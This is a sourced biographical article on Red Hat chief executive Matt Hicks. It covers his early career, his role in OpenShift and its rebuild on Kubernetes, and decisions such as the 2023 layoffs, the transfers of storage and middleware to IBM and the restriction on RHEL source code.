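# Matt Hicks: from Red Hat engineer to chief executive

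## From IBM consultant to Red Hat's IT department

Matt Hicks is president and chief executive of Red Hat, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that sells open-source software to businesses and has belonged to IBM since 2019. He took the post on 12 July 2022 and still held it when Millward (2026), in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, interviewed him for the trade publication CRN in late August 2026. Hicks studied computer engineering, worked as a consultant at IBM and joined Red Hat in the mid-2000s as a programmer in its IT department. He later helped found OpenShift, the company's platform for running applications, and ran all of Red Hat's products before he became chief executive.

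Little is public about Hicks's life outside work. ITPro's *Red Hat* (2024) noted that he had no Wikipedia page, though earlier chief executives of the company did. The main source for his years before Red Hat is interviews he gave after becoming chief executive.

### Selling code that anyone may copy

The licence of open-source software lets anyone read, change and redistribute its source code. A company cannot live on charging for copies, because its first customer may lawfully give copies to everyone else. eWeek reported Jim Whitehurst, who ran Red Hat from the end of 2007 until 2020, as saying that, apart from advertising, his company had the only model that made money from something free. He was exaggerating, since Novell was selling subscriptions to its own Linux in the same years. eWeek put Red Hat's 2008 revenue at $652 million, up $129 million from 2007, after a rise of $123 million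 the year before. That puts 2006 revenue at about $400 million, roughly the size of the business Hicks joined.

Red Hat made its money from subscriptions, mainly to Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a version of the Linux operating system for businesses. An earlier product, Red Hat Linux, had been a free download. Paul Cormier, then the head of engineering and later Hicks's predecessor as chief executive, led the change to a paid subscription in the early 2000s. Red Hat called that change a pivotal moment when it announced Hicks's appointment.

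A subscriber pays for the work around the code. Asay (2008), in *Red Hat CIO*, described two parts of it: a fixed binary (the compiled, ready-to-run form of the software) and a way to keep that binary up to date without disturbing systems already in use. These two aims conflict. A bank that has tested its payment software on one build of Linux wants that build to stay the same, but new security holes keep being found in it and need fixing. Red Hat repairs the old version and changes as little else as it can. Hicks made much the same point in 2017, in remarks that appear in SiliconANGLE's *How Red Hat's new CEO Matt Hicks revealed his view of IT* (2022). He said customers could stay on some versions of RHEL for quite a while, and Red Hat earned its fee by "keeping things working".

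A forum post from JBoss, Red Hat's line of middleware (software that sits between an operating system and a company's applications), shows how this was priced in the later 2000s. Developers could subscribe to the JBoss programming tools for $99, without support. A $3,500 subscription included support from Red Hat and access to all its certified products, including RHEL. Anyone who wanted neither subscription could combine the free community versions and ask other users for help.

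Those community versions were the upstream. Upstream is the project where code is first developed, and downstream is a product or copy made from it. When Red Hat relaunched JBoss.org, it said that each of the site's 30-odd middleware projects would put out new releases quickly as free downloads. Once a release was ready for business use, Red Hat would build it into the JBoss Enterprise Platforms, which it sold with support. RHEL is likewise downstream of Linux. Companies also have to contribute code back to the upstream project, because one that only takes from it will eventually leave it without the contributions it needs. Hicks has called it "a bit of an art" to profit from a shared project while still contributing to it. The licence also binds Red Hat, so an outsider may make a downstream copy of Red Hat's own product.

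### Learning Linux, and selling himself

The fullest account of Matt Hicks's early years is an October 2022 podcast transcript, Stack Overflow's *A chat with Red Hat's Matt Hicks on his path from developer*. He first tried to program at about six, on what he calls an IBM 8086. He didn't know how computers worked and couldn't make it do anything, but the attempt fascinated him, and he later took whatever programming classes his schools offered.

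Hicks chose to study computer engineering at university. The Enterprisers Project's *Matt Hicks*, an older biography, gives the university as Georgia Tech. The subject focused more on hardware than he liked. He expected it to lead to a career making chips in a "bunny suit", the overall that clean-room workers wear, which he did not particularly want.

Hicks found Linux in the mid-1990s. He could compile it and run it on his own machine, and he could read its source code to see how somebody had solved a problem. Makers of commercial operating systems generally kept their code to themselves, and he says he probably had no access to that style of programming before university. He learned from mailing lists and from printed books he bought at Borders and Barnes & Noble, which he now thinks was a rather inefficient way to learn. He told FutureCIO, in *From tech enthusiast to CEO*, that he was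 lucky to be a student while Linux on Intel processors was displacing Sun's computers, which used the company's own chips and operating system.

While still a student, he also consulted for several companies and bought a laptop so he could reproduce their systems on it. Much of the work involved Java, then a young programming language, and servlets, which are Java programs that run on a web server and answer browser requests. He set up systems for training teams, built online shops for alumni organisations and helped at a startup, which no account names. Official biographies mention "startup experience" next to his time at IBM without giving dates, but by his own account he worked with at least one startup as a student.

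Hicks graduated in the aftermath of the dot-com crash and took a consulting job at IBM. He told FutureCIO that the economy was terrible and that he had to learn early how to sell his skills to stay employed. As in his student work, he went into companies, found out what they were doing with software and helped them with it. SiliconANGLE describes the job as four years as a developer in IBM's software group, and IBM's *Matt Hicks* mentions engineering roles. A consultant who installs and adapts software could fit all of these labels. If he spent the four years before joining Red Hat at IBM, he started there in 2001 or 2002, which fits his memory of the crash.

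### Linux next to AIX

Hicks's years at IBM changed what he wanted from Linux. *From software developer to CEO* (Hi-Network, 2022) reproduces Stephanie Condon's August 2022 ZDNet interview with him about the change. Before IBM, he was a consumer who bought boxed copies of Linux at the electronics chain Best Buy because he loved the idea of it. At IBM he installed it for large companies alongside AIX, IBM's own version of Unix, the older family of operating systems on which Linux is modelled.

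Companies that ran AIX could call a large supplier when something broke. Hicks was there on a temporary contract, so whatever he installed "has to have credibility", as he told Condon. Clients could not draw on his knowledge of Linux after he left, but they could still get support for RHEL from Red Hat, which is presumably what he meant when he said that RHEL "delivered". He was speaking about three weeks after becoming head of Red Hat, and he named no client and gave no figures. His account explains why he came round to a paid version of Linux, but it is weak evidence of how well RHEL performed against AIX.

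Many Linux developers had still not accepted RHEL. Hicks remembers "a significant amount of angst" over it, with people asking whether Red Hat was abandoning open source or had found a way to pay for more of it. He understood both camps because he had been the hobbyist with the box from Best Buy and later had to justify the software to a client. He told Condon that he was drawn to Red Hat by the tension between keeping its code open to everyone, including competitors, and making something customers would pay for. He thinks the problem has hardly changed since.

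Hicks gave FutureCIO a shorter reason for joining Red Hat, saying he "wanted to go to the source of Linux". He told ITPro that he had become "the Linux guy at IBM". Red Hat is, strictly speaking, downstream of Linux, but people there worked on Linux for a living, and that was close enough for a consultant who had been fitting in Linux work alongside IBM's own system.

### Perl into Java

Hicks joined Red Hat's IT team as a developer to port Perl applications to Java, as he recalled in a letter to staff on the day he was appointed chief executive. Porting a program means reworking it to run in a different setting, in this case another programming language. Programmers in the 1990s used Perl heavily for websites and quick administrative scripts. Java, which Hicks had been writing since his student days, was by then a common choice for large business systems. His first task had little to do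 with Linux itself, and the applications served only Red Hat's own employees.

The department sometimes produced software for use outside the company. In the later 2000s Red Hat released Genome, a set of tools its IT staff had written for defining a Linux system's setup and reproducing it elsewhere. Red Hat announced it as the first of many open-source projects from the department. Genome gives an idea of the work going on where Hicks was employed, though nothing connects him with it.

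Sources disagree about whether Hicks joined Red Hat in 2005 or 2006. Red Hat's announcement and his own letter both say he started in 2006 as a developer. Axios' *Red Hat's new CEO eyes future growth in cars and edge computing* (2022), the ZDNet interview and SiliconANGLE's (2022) news report on the day of the appointment also give 2006. SiliconANGLE's longer profile, published a week later, says he joined in 2005 as an engineering team lead for IT. OpenShift Commons (2025), the site of OpenShift's user community, also gives 2005. Its page is dated September 2025 but introduces Hicks as an executive vice president, a title he gave up in July 2022, so the text must be older than the page. The biography at The Enterprisers Project may also support 2005. It gives him 12 years at Red Hat and says OpenShift was founded six years earlier. Since OpenShift appeared in 2011, this suggests that the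 biography was written in 2017 and that he arrived in 2005.

The evidence better supports 2006 as the year Hicks joined Red Hat. He has pointed to that year twice, in the letter and in 2024, when he told ITPro that the company had drawn him in 18 years earlier. Red Hat's current material agrees. His own account is stronger evidence than the number of news reports giving either year, because the reporters of July 2022 probably took the year from Red Hat's announcement. Still, 2005 is unlikely to be one reporter's mistake, since it also appears in an older biography on a site that Red Hat sponsors. An offer late in 2005 and a first day early in 2006 would explain both dates, but no source reports this.

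Hicks more likely joined Red Hat as a developer than as a team lead. He has twice described the Perl work as the job he started in, and he told Stack Overflow that he moved from engineer to manager while in IT. SiliconANGLE's profile may have mistaken a later title for his first.

Hicks had made his name by writing code, and he assumed at first that this would make him good at leading programmers. It gave him some standing with that first team, but he found that it "doesn't go very far". His job was to coach other people until one of them was the best programmer on the team. He says he now passes this lesson on to new managers. He enjoyed coaching more than he had expected and dates his taste for management from it, though he worried about letting his own skills go stale and moved in and out of management afterwards.

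Hicks also learned about the rest of the company while working in IT. He told FutureCIO that he would probably not have succeeded as chief executive without "five hard years" spent learning how customer service, legal, operations and engineering worked, and that he even went on the road with the sales staff. Internal developers are well placed to learn this, since they have to understand how each department works to write software that suits it. Still, hindsight may have made those years seem more useful to him. In 2024 he had told ITPro that most of his career had been in engineering, that he had come close to finance and sales only as chief executive, and that the experience had been "a whirlwind of learning". His years in IT seem to have given him a working knowledge of the other departments, but much less than he would have gained by running one.

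Hicks wrote in his letter that he might never have become chief executive if he had stayed on his original career path and not volunteered for certain projects. The most important of these moved him from IT to product engineering, where he stopped managing for a while and went back to writing code, working on the software that became OpenShift.

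## Building OpenShift and rebuilding it on Kubernetes

Hicks left IT to work on a platform as a service (PaaS), which runs a developer's application without the developer managing the machines beneath it. Around 2010, a programmer in a large company who had finished a web application typically needed someone in operations to set up and maintain a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others). Heroku, a public PaaS, had removed that step by running the code developers sent it. In a history for OpenShift's tenth anniversary, Red Hat recalled IT chiefs who wanted the same speed for their programmers but had limited ability to move company applications to a public cloud.

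Red Hat's answer was a PaaS that would run wherever RHEL ran, in a customer's own data centre or on rented machines. Running software across both is known as hybrid cloud. The company was also protecting itself. RedMonk, an analyst firm that counted Red Hat among its clients, wrote in *Deconstructing Red Hat's OpenShift* (2011) that Red Hat would struggle to compete if the cloud market settled on a single closed platform, as the operating system market once had.

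### Makara, a closed launch and version 1.0

Red Hat dates the first development work on OpenShift to early 2010. That November it bought Makara, a twelve-person company in Redwood City, California, whose software deployed, monitored and scaled applications in the cloud. RedMonk reported that Makara's chief executive, Issac Roth, got the job of building Red Hat's PaaS and could draw on people from across the company, including internal IT. This may be how Hicks came to the project, though RedMonk does not name him and no source gives a date for his move. He told FutureCIO that he arrived at the beginning and that sometimes "you just have to be in the right place at the right time". He told Stack Overflow that he joined as an engineer with no staff.

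It is unclear how much of OpenShift came from Makara. Red Hat had started work on the product before it bought Makara, so VentureBeat oversimplified when it wrote in 2022 that Red Hat had rebranded Makara's technology as OpenShift. VentureBeat also wrote that the original code "didn't quite work out". RedMonk described the product at launch as Makara's code combined with RHEL's isolation features, JBoss software and other pieces.

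Red Hat launched OpenShift on 4 May 2011 as a trial service that was not yet fit for production use. It ran on Amazon's machines and accepted applications in Java, PHP, Python and Ruby. The basic level was free, so Red Hat paid Amazon to run its users' programs. Whitehurst, then chief executive, told investors that OpenShift was "as much a business model beta as it is a technology beta" and that it brought in no revenue.

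OpenShift's code was closed, which was awkward for a company that sold open-source software. Red Hat's chief technology officer, Brian Stevens, promised RedMonk that the company would open the code but gave no date. Red Hat released it almost a year later, at the end of April 2012. SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat Finally Open Sources OpenShift PaaS* (2012) cited an analyst who said Red Hat first had to make sure it could legally publish all of Makara's code. The analyst also thought Red Hat had lost developers' attention because of the delay, since VMware had launched an open-source rival, Cloud Foundry, in April 2011.

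Some large companies wanted OpenShift in their own data centres. Ashesh Badani, later Red Hat's chief product officer, named FICO, CA and Cisco among them in an article for the company. Red Hat released OpenShift Enterprise 1.0 for such customers in November 2012. Badani also wrote that users had deployed more than 2.5 million applications on the public service in its first four years. Every developer got three free slots with no time limit, so the number is a poor measure of paid use.

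Hicks was managing again by then. According to VentureBeat, he was director of OpenShift engineering from 2012, and the earliest interview that gives him the title dates from March 2013. In that interview, *OpenShift Origin and the community with Matt Hicks* (Haff, 2013), his Red Hat colleague Haff asked him how outsiders could contribute. Hicks said that OpenShift had started out with open code but not an open community, since outsiders could not take part at a low level. He did not mention the year in which the code was closed too.

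The rest of the interview describes his work as director. His team had opened its plans and design proposals to the public and automated the first check on every contribution. A program ran thousands of tests on each proposed change, using machines rented from Amazon at a cost of about 25 cents, and a person reviewed the change only if it passed. Accepted changes went into OpenShift Origin, the upstream project. Red Hat then added them to the public service and, after further testing, to the product that customers installed themselves.

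### One application on the first design

OpenShift ran applications in containers from the start. A container is an isolated package that holds an application and what it needs to run, and it shares its host machine's operating system. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so the same hardware can run many more containers than virtual machines. OpenShift's containers were called gears. Each gear was a slice of one machine's processor time, memory and storage, and RHEL's security features isolated it from the others.

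The gears sat on machines called nodes, which a separate machine called the broker managed. According to the OpenShift Origin architecture guide, the broker handled logins and web addresses, kept a database of users and applications, and sent the nodes instructions through a message queue. Each cartridge added a piece of software to a gear, such as PHP or a MySQL database.

Suppose a developer has written a booking site in PHP and wants to run three copies of it. She requests a new application from the broker and chooses to make it scalable, which she can only do when creating it. The broker sends a node a command to create a gear with the PHP cartridge in it, and gives the site a web address. The gear also contains a repository for Git, the tool programmers use to record changes to code and send them between machines. When she pushes her code to that repository, a script builds and starts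 the site. OpenShift creates more gears for the other two copies, and the first gear pushes the code to them. The first gear also runs HAProxy, a program that distributes visitors among the copies.

If a node holding one of the other two copies fails, HAProxy can still send visitors to the remaining two, so the site stays up with less capacity. An administrator has to restore the node. The procedure in Red Hat's *Recovering Failed Node Hosts* is to set up a new machine with the same name and network address as the failed one, copy over its configuration, attach a backup of the gears, run a repair tool and restart. An application with several copies could not be recovered onto a machine with a different network address. Red Hat added that customers would rarely need the procedure, particularly if their nodes were virtual machines on fault-tolerant hardware.

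Losing the node that held the first gear, which Red Hat called the head gear, was worse. In a 2015 bug report about another repair tool, Red Hat engineers wrote that an application without its head gear could not be recovered, and that the tool should offer to delete it cleanly instead of damaging it further. Three copies therefore protected the site if some machines were lost, but not if the one holding the head gear was.

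### The same application on version 3

Red Hat rebuilt the platform for version 3, released in 2015. Kubernetes took over the broker's work. It is open-source software, begun at Google, that places, connects and restarts containers across many machines. Containers in the Docker format replaced gears. Docker, an open-source project, had made containers much easier to package and share. The table is based on Red Hat's *Comparing OpenShift Enterprise 2 and OpenShift Enterprise 3*.

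| Job | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the machines | Broker, with a database and a message queue | Master running Kubernetes, with a data store called etcd |
| Isolating a running copy | Gear | Docker container, grouped with others in a pod |
| Supplying the language or database | Cartridge | Image |
| Building the code | Inside the application's own gear | In a separate container |
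| Bringing in web traffic | Defaults set by the cartridge | Routes set up separately from the image |

An image is a fixed file that any machine in the system can use to start an identical container. A cartridge mixed Red Hat's material with the developer's and came with its own instructions for building and connecting the application. The old design also prevented two applications from sharing a database, although a single application could have a PHP part and a MySQL database.

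On version 3, the developer of the booking site points OpenShift at her code, which can stay in a repository elsewhere, and picks a PHP image to build on. OpenShift builds the site in a separate container and stores the result as a new image. When she asks for three copies, Kubernetes starts three pods, ideally on three different machines. A service gives the group one fixed address, so other parts of the system can reach the copies wherever they run. A route connects the service to the site's public address.

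When one of the machines fails, a part of Kubernetes called the replication controller detects that only two copies are running where the developer asked for three. It requests another, which starts on a healthy machine from the stored image, and the service begins sending traffic to it. The new machine doesn't need the old one's name or address, and the administrator can deal with the broken hardware later. Clayton Coleman, the engineer who designed much of version 3, described the principle as a loop that keeps checking "is this true?" and fixes whatever is not. But the image restores only the program, so any bookings the lost copy had saved on its machine's disk are gone unless the developer arranged for separate storage.

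Existing customers had to move to what Red Hat called a very different product. eWeek reported that the company was remaking all its cartridges in the Docker format and planned migration services for customers whose own applications had no equivalent yet.

Version 3 also required a lot of upkeep from customers. Coleman recalled that customers would set one of Kubernetes' hundreds of configuration options, the upstream project would later retire it, and their systems would break. Red Hat bought CoreOS, a company working on this problem, in early 2018. Version 4 followed in 2019 and tied each release of OpenShift to an exact version of Linux, so that the two updated together. It also made wide use of an idea from CoreOS called operators, which are programs that install and maintain other software.

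### One day to decide

Red Hat nearly built version 3 of OpenShift on something other than Kubernetes. Joe Fernandes, of OpenShift's product management, and Coleman were both involved. Fernandes wrote his account for Red Hat in 2016, and Coleman gave his in *OpenShift and Kubernetes, with Clayton Coleman* (2020), an episode of Google's Kubernetes Podcast.

In mid-2013 Red Hat decided to support Docker, and in September it announced that it would bring Docker into OpenShift. Docker could run a container on one machine but could not yet manage an application spread over many. In late 2013 and early 2014, Fernandes wrote, the OpenShift team looked at early efforts in the Docker community, thoroughly evaluated Mesos and experimented with a system of its own. Mesos was an established program for distributing work across large groups of machines, and companies already used it to process big data.

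Fernandes found from his old emails that Red Hat first met with Google about containers in early March 2014. Red Hat went to discuss Docker and learned there about Kubernetes, Google's new project for managing containers, then code-named "Seven of Nine". Google later demonstrated it to Hicks, Coleman, Daniel Riek and others from Red Hat engineering. Fernandes called it "love at first sight".

Coleman's account of the demonstration was more reserved. He found it really interesting but did not know whether Google would ever release any of it. Google kept changing its mind about open-sourcing the code, and at one point said its lawyers would not allow it.

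Red Hat meanwhile continued to develop its own system, GearD, and Hicks explained it in public. SiliconANGLE (2014) reported his presentation on 16 April, about six weeks after the meeting with Google. GearD connected Docker containers on different machines and let administrators start, stop and update them. Its website, OpenShift's *GEAR D*, called it "the core of the next generation of OpenShift Origin". Fernandes does not date the demonstration, so Hicks may or may not have seen Google's project by then, but Red Hat had not yet chosen Google's project.

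By June the team was about to choose Mesos, according to Coleman. Then, around a week before the first DockerCon, the Docker community's conference, Google called to say that it would open-source the code. Red Hat had a day to decide whether to join. Coleman talked it over with his boss and several product managers, and they agreed to join, even though Mesos was fairly mature and widely used, while they had seen Google's system demonstrated only once and had not yet seen its source code.

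Coleman does not name the boss. Hicks is an obvious candidate because he was OpenShift's director of engineering that spring, but neither account identifies Coleman's manager.

Coleman remembered announcing the decision at DockerCon, but the formal announcement probably came some weeks later, because Red Hat's statement that it was joining the project describes Kubernetes as recently launched. By October the developers had dropped GearD. One of them explained in a mailing-list exchange, Project Atomic's *geard -> Kubernetes* (2014), that Kubernetes could do everything GearD did and could also keep many customers safely apart on one system. With GearD and its companion software, any machine could announce a service to the rest, so one compromised machine could mislead the others.

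Fernandes's and Coleman's accounts agree on the main events but differ over how close the decision was. Fernandes said Red Hat chose Kubernetes for the technology, the community, and Google as a partner. He thought Mesos was complex and hard to extend, and that its add-ons for running containers were less capable than Kubernetes. He didn't mention a deadline or a plan to go with Mesos. Coleman didn't mention GearD.

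Fernandes is the better source for the date in March, because he checked it, but Coleman is more convincing on the decision itself. Fernandes was writing for his employer's blog during a Kubernetes conference, to explain why Red Hat "couldn't be happier" with its choice. Part of his case rests on later events, such as the rapid growth of the community, which nobody could have known about in June 2014. Coleman says little about Kubernetes was settled then except its name. He was recalling events from more than five years earlier, and a last-minute bet makes a good story, but his claim that Red Hat was a day away from choosing Mesos doesn't particularly flatter the company.

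### How far Hicks led OpenShift

Hicks did not lead OpenShift at the start. In the introduction to *SHIFT HAPPENED*, a podcast by Roth and Poelstra about the project's early years, Roth says Red Hat "handed the keys to me". Reports from the time support his claim. RedMonk said Roth had been given the task, and Computerworld described him as leading the PaaS team, with the title of "PaaS Master". For part of this period, Hicks was an engineer with nobody reporting to him.

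Red Hat and IBM have been careful in describing Hicks's role in OpenShift. Red Hat called him "a foundational member of the engineering team" when it appointed him chief executive, and IBM calls him a founding engineer. A 2013 biography on the PuppetConf site uses much the same wording, so the company did not invent the description once he was in charge. If he led the development of Red Hat's most important new product, the company had every reason to say so when it announced his appointment.

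Hicks led OpenShift's engineers from 2012 or early 2013 and was still leading them when Red Hat turned to Kubernetes. He was among the first people at Red Hat to see it. No source records how he thought it compared with Mesos, or whether he was in the discussion on the last day. By the summer of 2015 he was promoting it, with keynotes on Docker and Kubernetes at Red Hat's DevNation conference and then at LinuxCon in Seattle.

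Coleman deserves more credit than Hicks for the design of version 3. The Kubernetes Podcast introduced him as the architect of OpenShift's reinvention and the first person outside Google to contribute to Kubernetes. He said his team added features Kubernetes lacked, such as ways to roll out new versions of an application and control who may change what, and that some of this work later shaped Kubernetes. He also said the product managers helped decide to adopt Kubernetes, and Fernandes and Badani both wrote that their teams had helped make that choice. It is fair to say that Hicks led the engineering team from about 2012, but saying he "led OpenShift" would credit him with Roth's job in the early period and some of Coleman's work later on.

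Hicks's work on OpenShift led to promotions. In August 2015, Red Hat (2015) gave his title as vice president of software engineering. By about 2017, when The Enterprisers Project seems to have written its biography of him, he was senior vice president of engineering. No source gives the date of either promotion.

As senior vice president, he was responsible for engineering all of Red Hat's products, including RHEL, the JBoss middleware, OpenShift, OpenStack (software for running a private cloud) and Ansible (a tool for automating the setup of machines). He was also responsible for the services Red Hat ran for customers, including OpenShift Online, which according to the biography handled millions of applications and billions of requests a day. He took on the business units that sold and planned these products later, as executive vice president.

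## Becoming chief executive and the decisions of the first years

IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019. When the deal closed, Whitehurst, still Red Hat's chief executive, told staff by email that the company would "remain a distinct unit in IBM". Red Hat's software ran on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with IBM, and it would have been less useful to customers of those clouds if Red Hat had favoured IBM. In 2020 Whitehurst became IBM's president and Cormier replaced him at Red Hat.

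No source gives the date of Hicks's promotion to executive vice president of Products and Technologies. He held the post by late April 2021, when AIwire (2021) quoted him under that title and Red Hat's *Find your inspiration by hearing from industry pioneers* listed him as a speaker at the company's annual conference. His speaker biography described him as responsible for product engineering across "much of the company's portfolio". In July 2022 Red Hat said he had been in charge of all its product strategy and engineering, and IBM's biography adds customer support. The job may have grown, but Red Hat also used the narrower description that month, with his letter to staff, so the difference may only be loose wording.

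Red Hat released several products under him in the spring of 2021. Some were managed cloud services, which Red Hat runs for the customer. Hicks told IT World Canada that customers wanted more than just OpenShift managed for them, but still needed the services to fit with the rest of their hybrid cloud. Another release, OpenShift Platform Plus, added tools for securing containers, managing many groups of machines and storing container images. The security tool came from StackRox, which Red Hat had recently bought. Red Hat also credits his tenure with edge computing versions of its products, which run software close to where people or machines use it, for instance in a factory or a phone mast. None of these accounts identifies a product that he proposed himself.

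The post also made him a public representative of the company. In January 2022 he and two colleagues attended a White House meeting on open-source software security, according to a Red Hat statement (2022).

### The handover of July 2022

When Hicks took over on 12 July 2022, Cormier became chairman. Both men reported to Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive. Cormier stayed involved in acquisitions, having led more than 26, and in relations with large customers. In a letter to staff, Cormier wrote that he and Hicks had been planning for the handover since Cormier became chief executive in 2020. Krishna said he valued Hicks's technical knowledge of the whole product range.

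Hicks built his letter to staff around three values. The first was passion with respect, by which he meant arguing hard about ideas without attacking the people who held them. The second was contribution with accountability. He said that anyone could influence the company, even an intern, but that their work had to advance its strategy. He recalled that a boss at the bagel bakery where he worked as a teenager used to tell the staff, "we all empty the trash around here". The third was realising potential, and he asked managers to take chances on people without the expected background.

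Two passages were more relevant to what followed. Hicks wrote that Red Hat's openness had "never meant we work as a democracy", or even that staff would reach a consensus. Once the company had made a decision, those who had argued against it would sometimes have to "disagree and commit". He also called for Red Hat to simplify by cutting its plans to the smallest set of things it needed to deliver hybrid cloud, and trying to be the best at those. He did not name any products or jobs that would be cut.

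Hicks wanted to extend Red Hat's strength in customers' own data centres to the public cloud and eventually to the edge. He described this as a three- to five-year task in an interview later in 2022, Computer Weekly's *Red Hat CEO on OpenShift roadmap, competitive play*, and estimated that companies had so far moved only a quarter of their computing work to the cloud.

### Cutting about 800 jobs

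On 24 April 2023 Hicks told staff that Red Hat would cut just under 4% of its workforce. A spokesperson confirmed to CIO Dive (2023) that this meant roughly 800 of 20,000 jobs. The company would cut general and administrative jobs in every department and spare people who sold directly to customers or built products. In the United States, those leaving would get what Hicks called above-market severance pay, three to six months of medical cover and six months of help finding work.

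Hicks argued in the email that a decade of growth had left Red Hat spending too much on its internal workings. He said teams kept taking on new work and rarely dropped any, and as they grew they put more into processes than into outcomes. He wanted to move the money to products and customers, and he named public cloud, edge computing, telecommunications and cars as markets where the company had to move quickly.

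AI was not on that list. A month later, in CRN's *CEO Matt Hicks On Red Hat Layoffs, IBM's Open Source Vision* (2023), Hicks gave it as a main reason, saying Red Hat needed enough engineers and sales staff to take advantage of "this moment of AI". He was speaking at a conference where the company had just announced new AI products, which may explain the change of emphasis. He also called layoffs "a healthy thing that you have to do every once in awhile", a much more casual tone than in the email, where he had apologised to the people leaving.

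Red Hat was still growing, and Hicks admitted in the email that this was hard to reconcile with layoffs. In July 2022 he had told Axios that the company needed to hire and was "in a good spot" on costs. Growth had slowed since then. IBM had reported that Red Hat's revenue grew 10% in the last quarter of 2022, which Fortune (2023) called slow for a unit that had regularly grown by more than 20%. Growth fell to 8% in the next quarter. WRAL TechWire (2023), a business news site in Red Hat's home region, noted that this was the lowest rate since IBM bought the company, that Hicks had not mentioned revenue in his email, and that Krishna had been talking for months about saving money. IBM had laid off 3,900 of its own employees in January.

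The timing suggests that slower growth and IBM's cost-cutting both contributed to the cut, although no source shows that Krishna ordered it. Hicks presented it as a decision by Red Hat's own leaders and told Techzine in 2025 that it was the hardest he had made as chief executive.

Red Hat has not published how much the cut saved or where the money went, so it is hard to tell whether it achieved its purpose. Employees who build products were protected only in that round. Red Hat later closed its engineering operation in China, and Chinascope reported that about 419 people would lose their jobs at the end of July 2026. The company attributed the closure to a strategy for choosing its sites worldwide.

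### Fewer products, and more work at IBM

IBM announced the first large transfer in October 2022, less than three months after Hicks took over. Red Hat's storage developers and their product plans would join IBM's own storage business by the start of 2023 (IBM, 2022). The main products were Ceph, which combines the disks of many machines into one store, and OpenShift Data Foundation, which supplies storage to applications running on OpenShift. Red Hat would continue selling both to its platform customers, and IBM promised to keep them open source.

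Hicks later told CRN that Ceph had good technology and a thriving community, but that Red Hat "only knew how to attach it to the platforms", which had held the technology back, whereas IBM knew how to sell storage as a product in itself. Analysts at the Futurum Group were less sure that customers would gain. In *IBM Adds Red Hat Storage Capabilities to its IBM Storage Business Unit*, they accepted that the move would help IBM get more out of its purchase, but pointed out that IT departments were being asked to place a broad bet on IBM Storage.

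In the same 2023 interview, Hicks said Red Hat and IBM had found "some really stable swim lanes". In February 2025, he told staff in *Evolving our middleware strategy* that Red Hat's middleware engineers and product managers would join IBM. Red Hat had bought the middleware business, JBoss, in 2006. IBM had a competing line called WebSphere, so as Red Hat's owner it was paying for two sets of products that ran Java applications.

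Hicks gave the state of Java as the reason. Free community support for Java 8, an old but common version, was ending, and companies had to move many applications to versions that worked quite differently. He argued that IBM and Red Hat could offer those customers a single solution. As with storage, Red Hat would keep selling and supporting the products, and the code would stay open.

Matej Novotny (2025), in *Red Hat Middleware Strategy*, wrote that the news of the transfer surprised the team behind Weld, one of the affected Java projects. Hicks aimed to complete the transfer in May 2025, subject to local labour law, but some people moved later. Mesnil (2025), in *Working @ IBM*, announced on 1 September that he now had the "same team, same project - with a shorter email". In December IBM released its own edition of Quarkus, a Java framework from Red Hat. Patterson (2025), in *Announcing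 the IBM Enterprise Build of Quarkus*, explained that Quarkus does more of its work when a program is built, so the finished program starts faster and uses less memory.

Hicks told Techzine that sales staff usually want as many products as possible to bargain with, but that he prefers to talk about fewer and be the best at them. After three years, he considered the results excellent. Andrew Tenaglia of Converge Technology Solutions, a Red Hat reseller, told CRN in 2023 that the focus on RHEL, OpenShift and Ansible helped his firm decide where to invest. Red Hat still sells most of the products it handed over, so Hicks has cut the number it develops more than the number it offers.

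### The limit on RHEL source code

Hicks's most disputed decision concerned copies of RHEL made by outsiders. Two changes led to the dispute, and only the second came while he was chief executive.

In December 2020 Red Hat announced the end of CentOS Linux, a free rebuild of RHEL. It had begun as a community project that Red Hat took over in 2014, as Hackaday's *Et tu Red Hat* (2023) recounted. Red Hat replaced it with CentOS Stream, the public version developed just ahead of RHEL. Cormier was chief executive at the time. Hicks, already a senior product executive, may have had a say in the decision, but no source describes his part in it. Users who wanted a free, exact equivalent of RHEL moved to new rebuilds, mainly AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux.

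The second change came on 21 June 2023. Until then, Red Hat had posted the source code of current RHEL releases, with its own branding removed, on a public site, git.centos.org. From that day it published only the code of CentOS Stream. Paying customers and partners could still get the RHEL code through a private website, under the terms of their subscription agreement. Josh Boyer of Red Hat told the CentOS developers' mailing list that the limit applied immediately to RHEL 8 and 9 but not to RHEL 7.

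When Red Hat fixed a security hole in RHEL 9 under the old arrangement, a rebuilder's automated system could download the fixed package, compile it and send its users practically the same program that Red Hat's customers got. CentOS Stream also receives such fixes, but it runs ahead of RHEL, so they may come mixed with newer changes. A rebuilder that promises an exact copy of RHEL, bugs included, now has to work out which code RHEL contains or get the RHEL source some other way.

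Red Hat changed its explanation within days. Mike McGrath, the vice president who leads RHEL's development, first wrote that maintaining a second, redundant set of public code was inefficient. After an angry response, he made the commercial argument that Red Hat pays people to repair code that is five or ten years old, while some very large IT organisations wanted the benefit without paying. He no longer believed that free rebuilds turned their users into customers, and he called rebuilding without adding anything "a real threat to open source companies everywhere". The second explanation is more convincing, because saving the cost of a code repository would hardly have been worth such a quarrel.

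Rocky Linux (2023) replied the next day that the decision had disrupted its automated builds, but that it already had a temporary solution and its users would notice no difference. The physics laboratory CERN was in close contact with the AlmaLinux team and reported in *June news* (2023) that AlmaLinux was also making short-term fixes and discussing a longer-term one with Red Hat.

Other critics objected on principle, partly because Red Hat had gone back on its word. In a Q&A about the move to Stream, the CentOS Project had assured users that RHEL's source would stay on git.centos.org and that nothing about its publication would change. In June 2023 it had to add a correction underneath. On a Fedora mailing list, Philip Wyett asked why anyone should contribute to Fedora, the fast-moving community version of Linux upstream of RHEL, if Red Hat would lock the work down in other products.

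Critics and defenders of Red Hat also argued about the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel and many other programs in RHEL. On a CentOS mailing list (2023), one participant wrote that the spirit of the GPL was to force sharing and stop companies commercialising volunteers' work. Another replied that the licence has always allowed commercial use and entitles customers to the source code of the software they receive. On that reading, Red Hat has no duty to publish RHEL's code to everyone. McGrath insisted that the company complied with the licence. The complaint about the broken assurance is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the licence requires.

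Some people thought the change was smaller than it looked. Gordon Messmer pointed out on the Fedora list that Red Hat had only ever published the newest branch of each major version. It had withheld the updates it made for customers who paid to stay on older branches, so outsiders had never seen all of RHEL's code.

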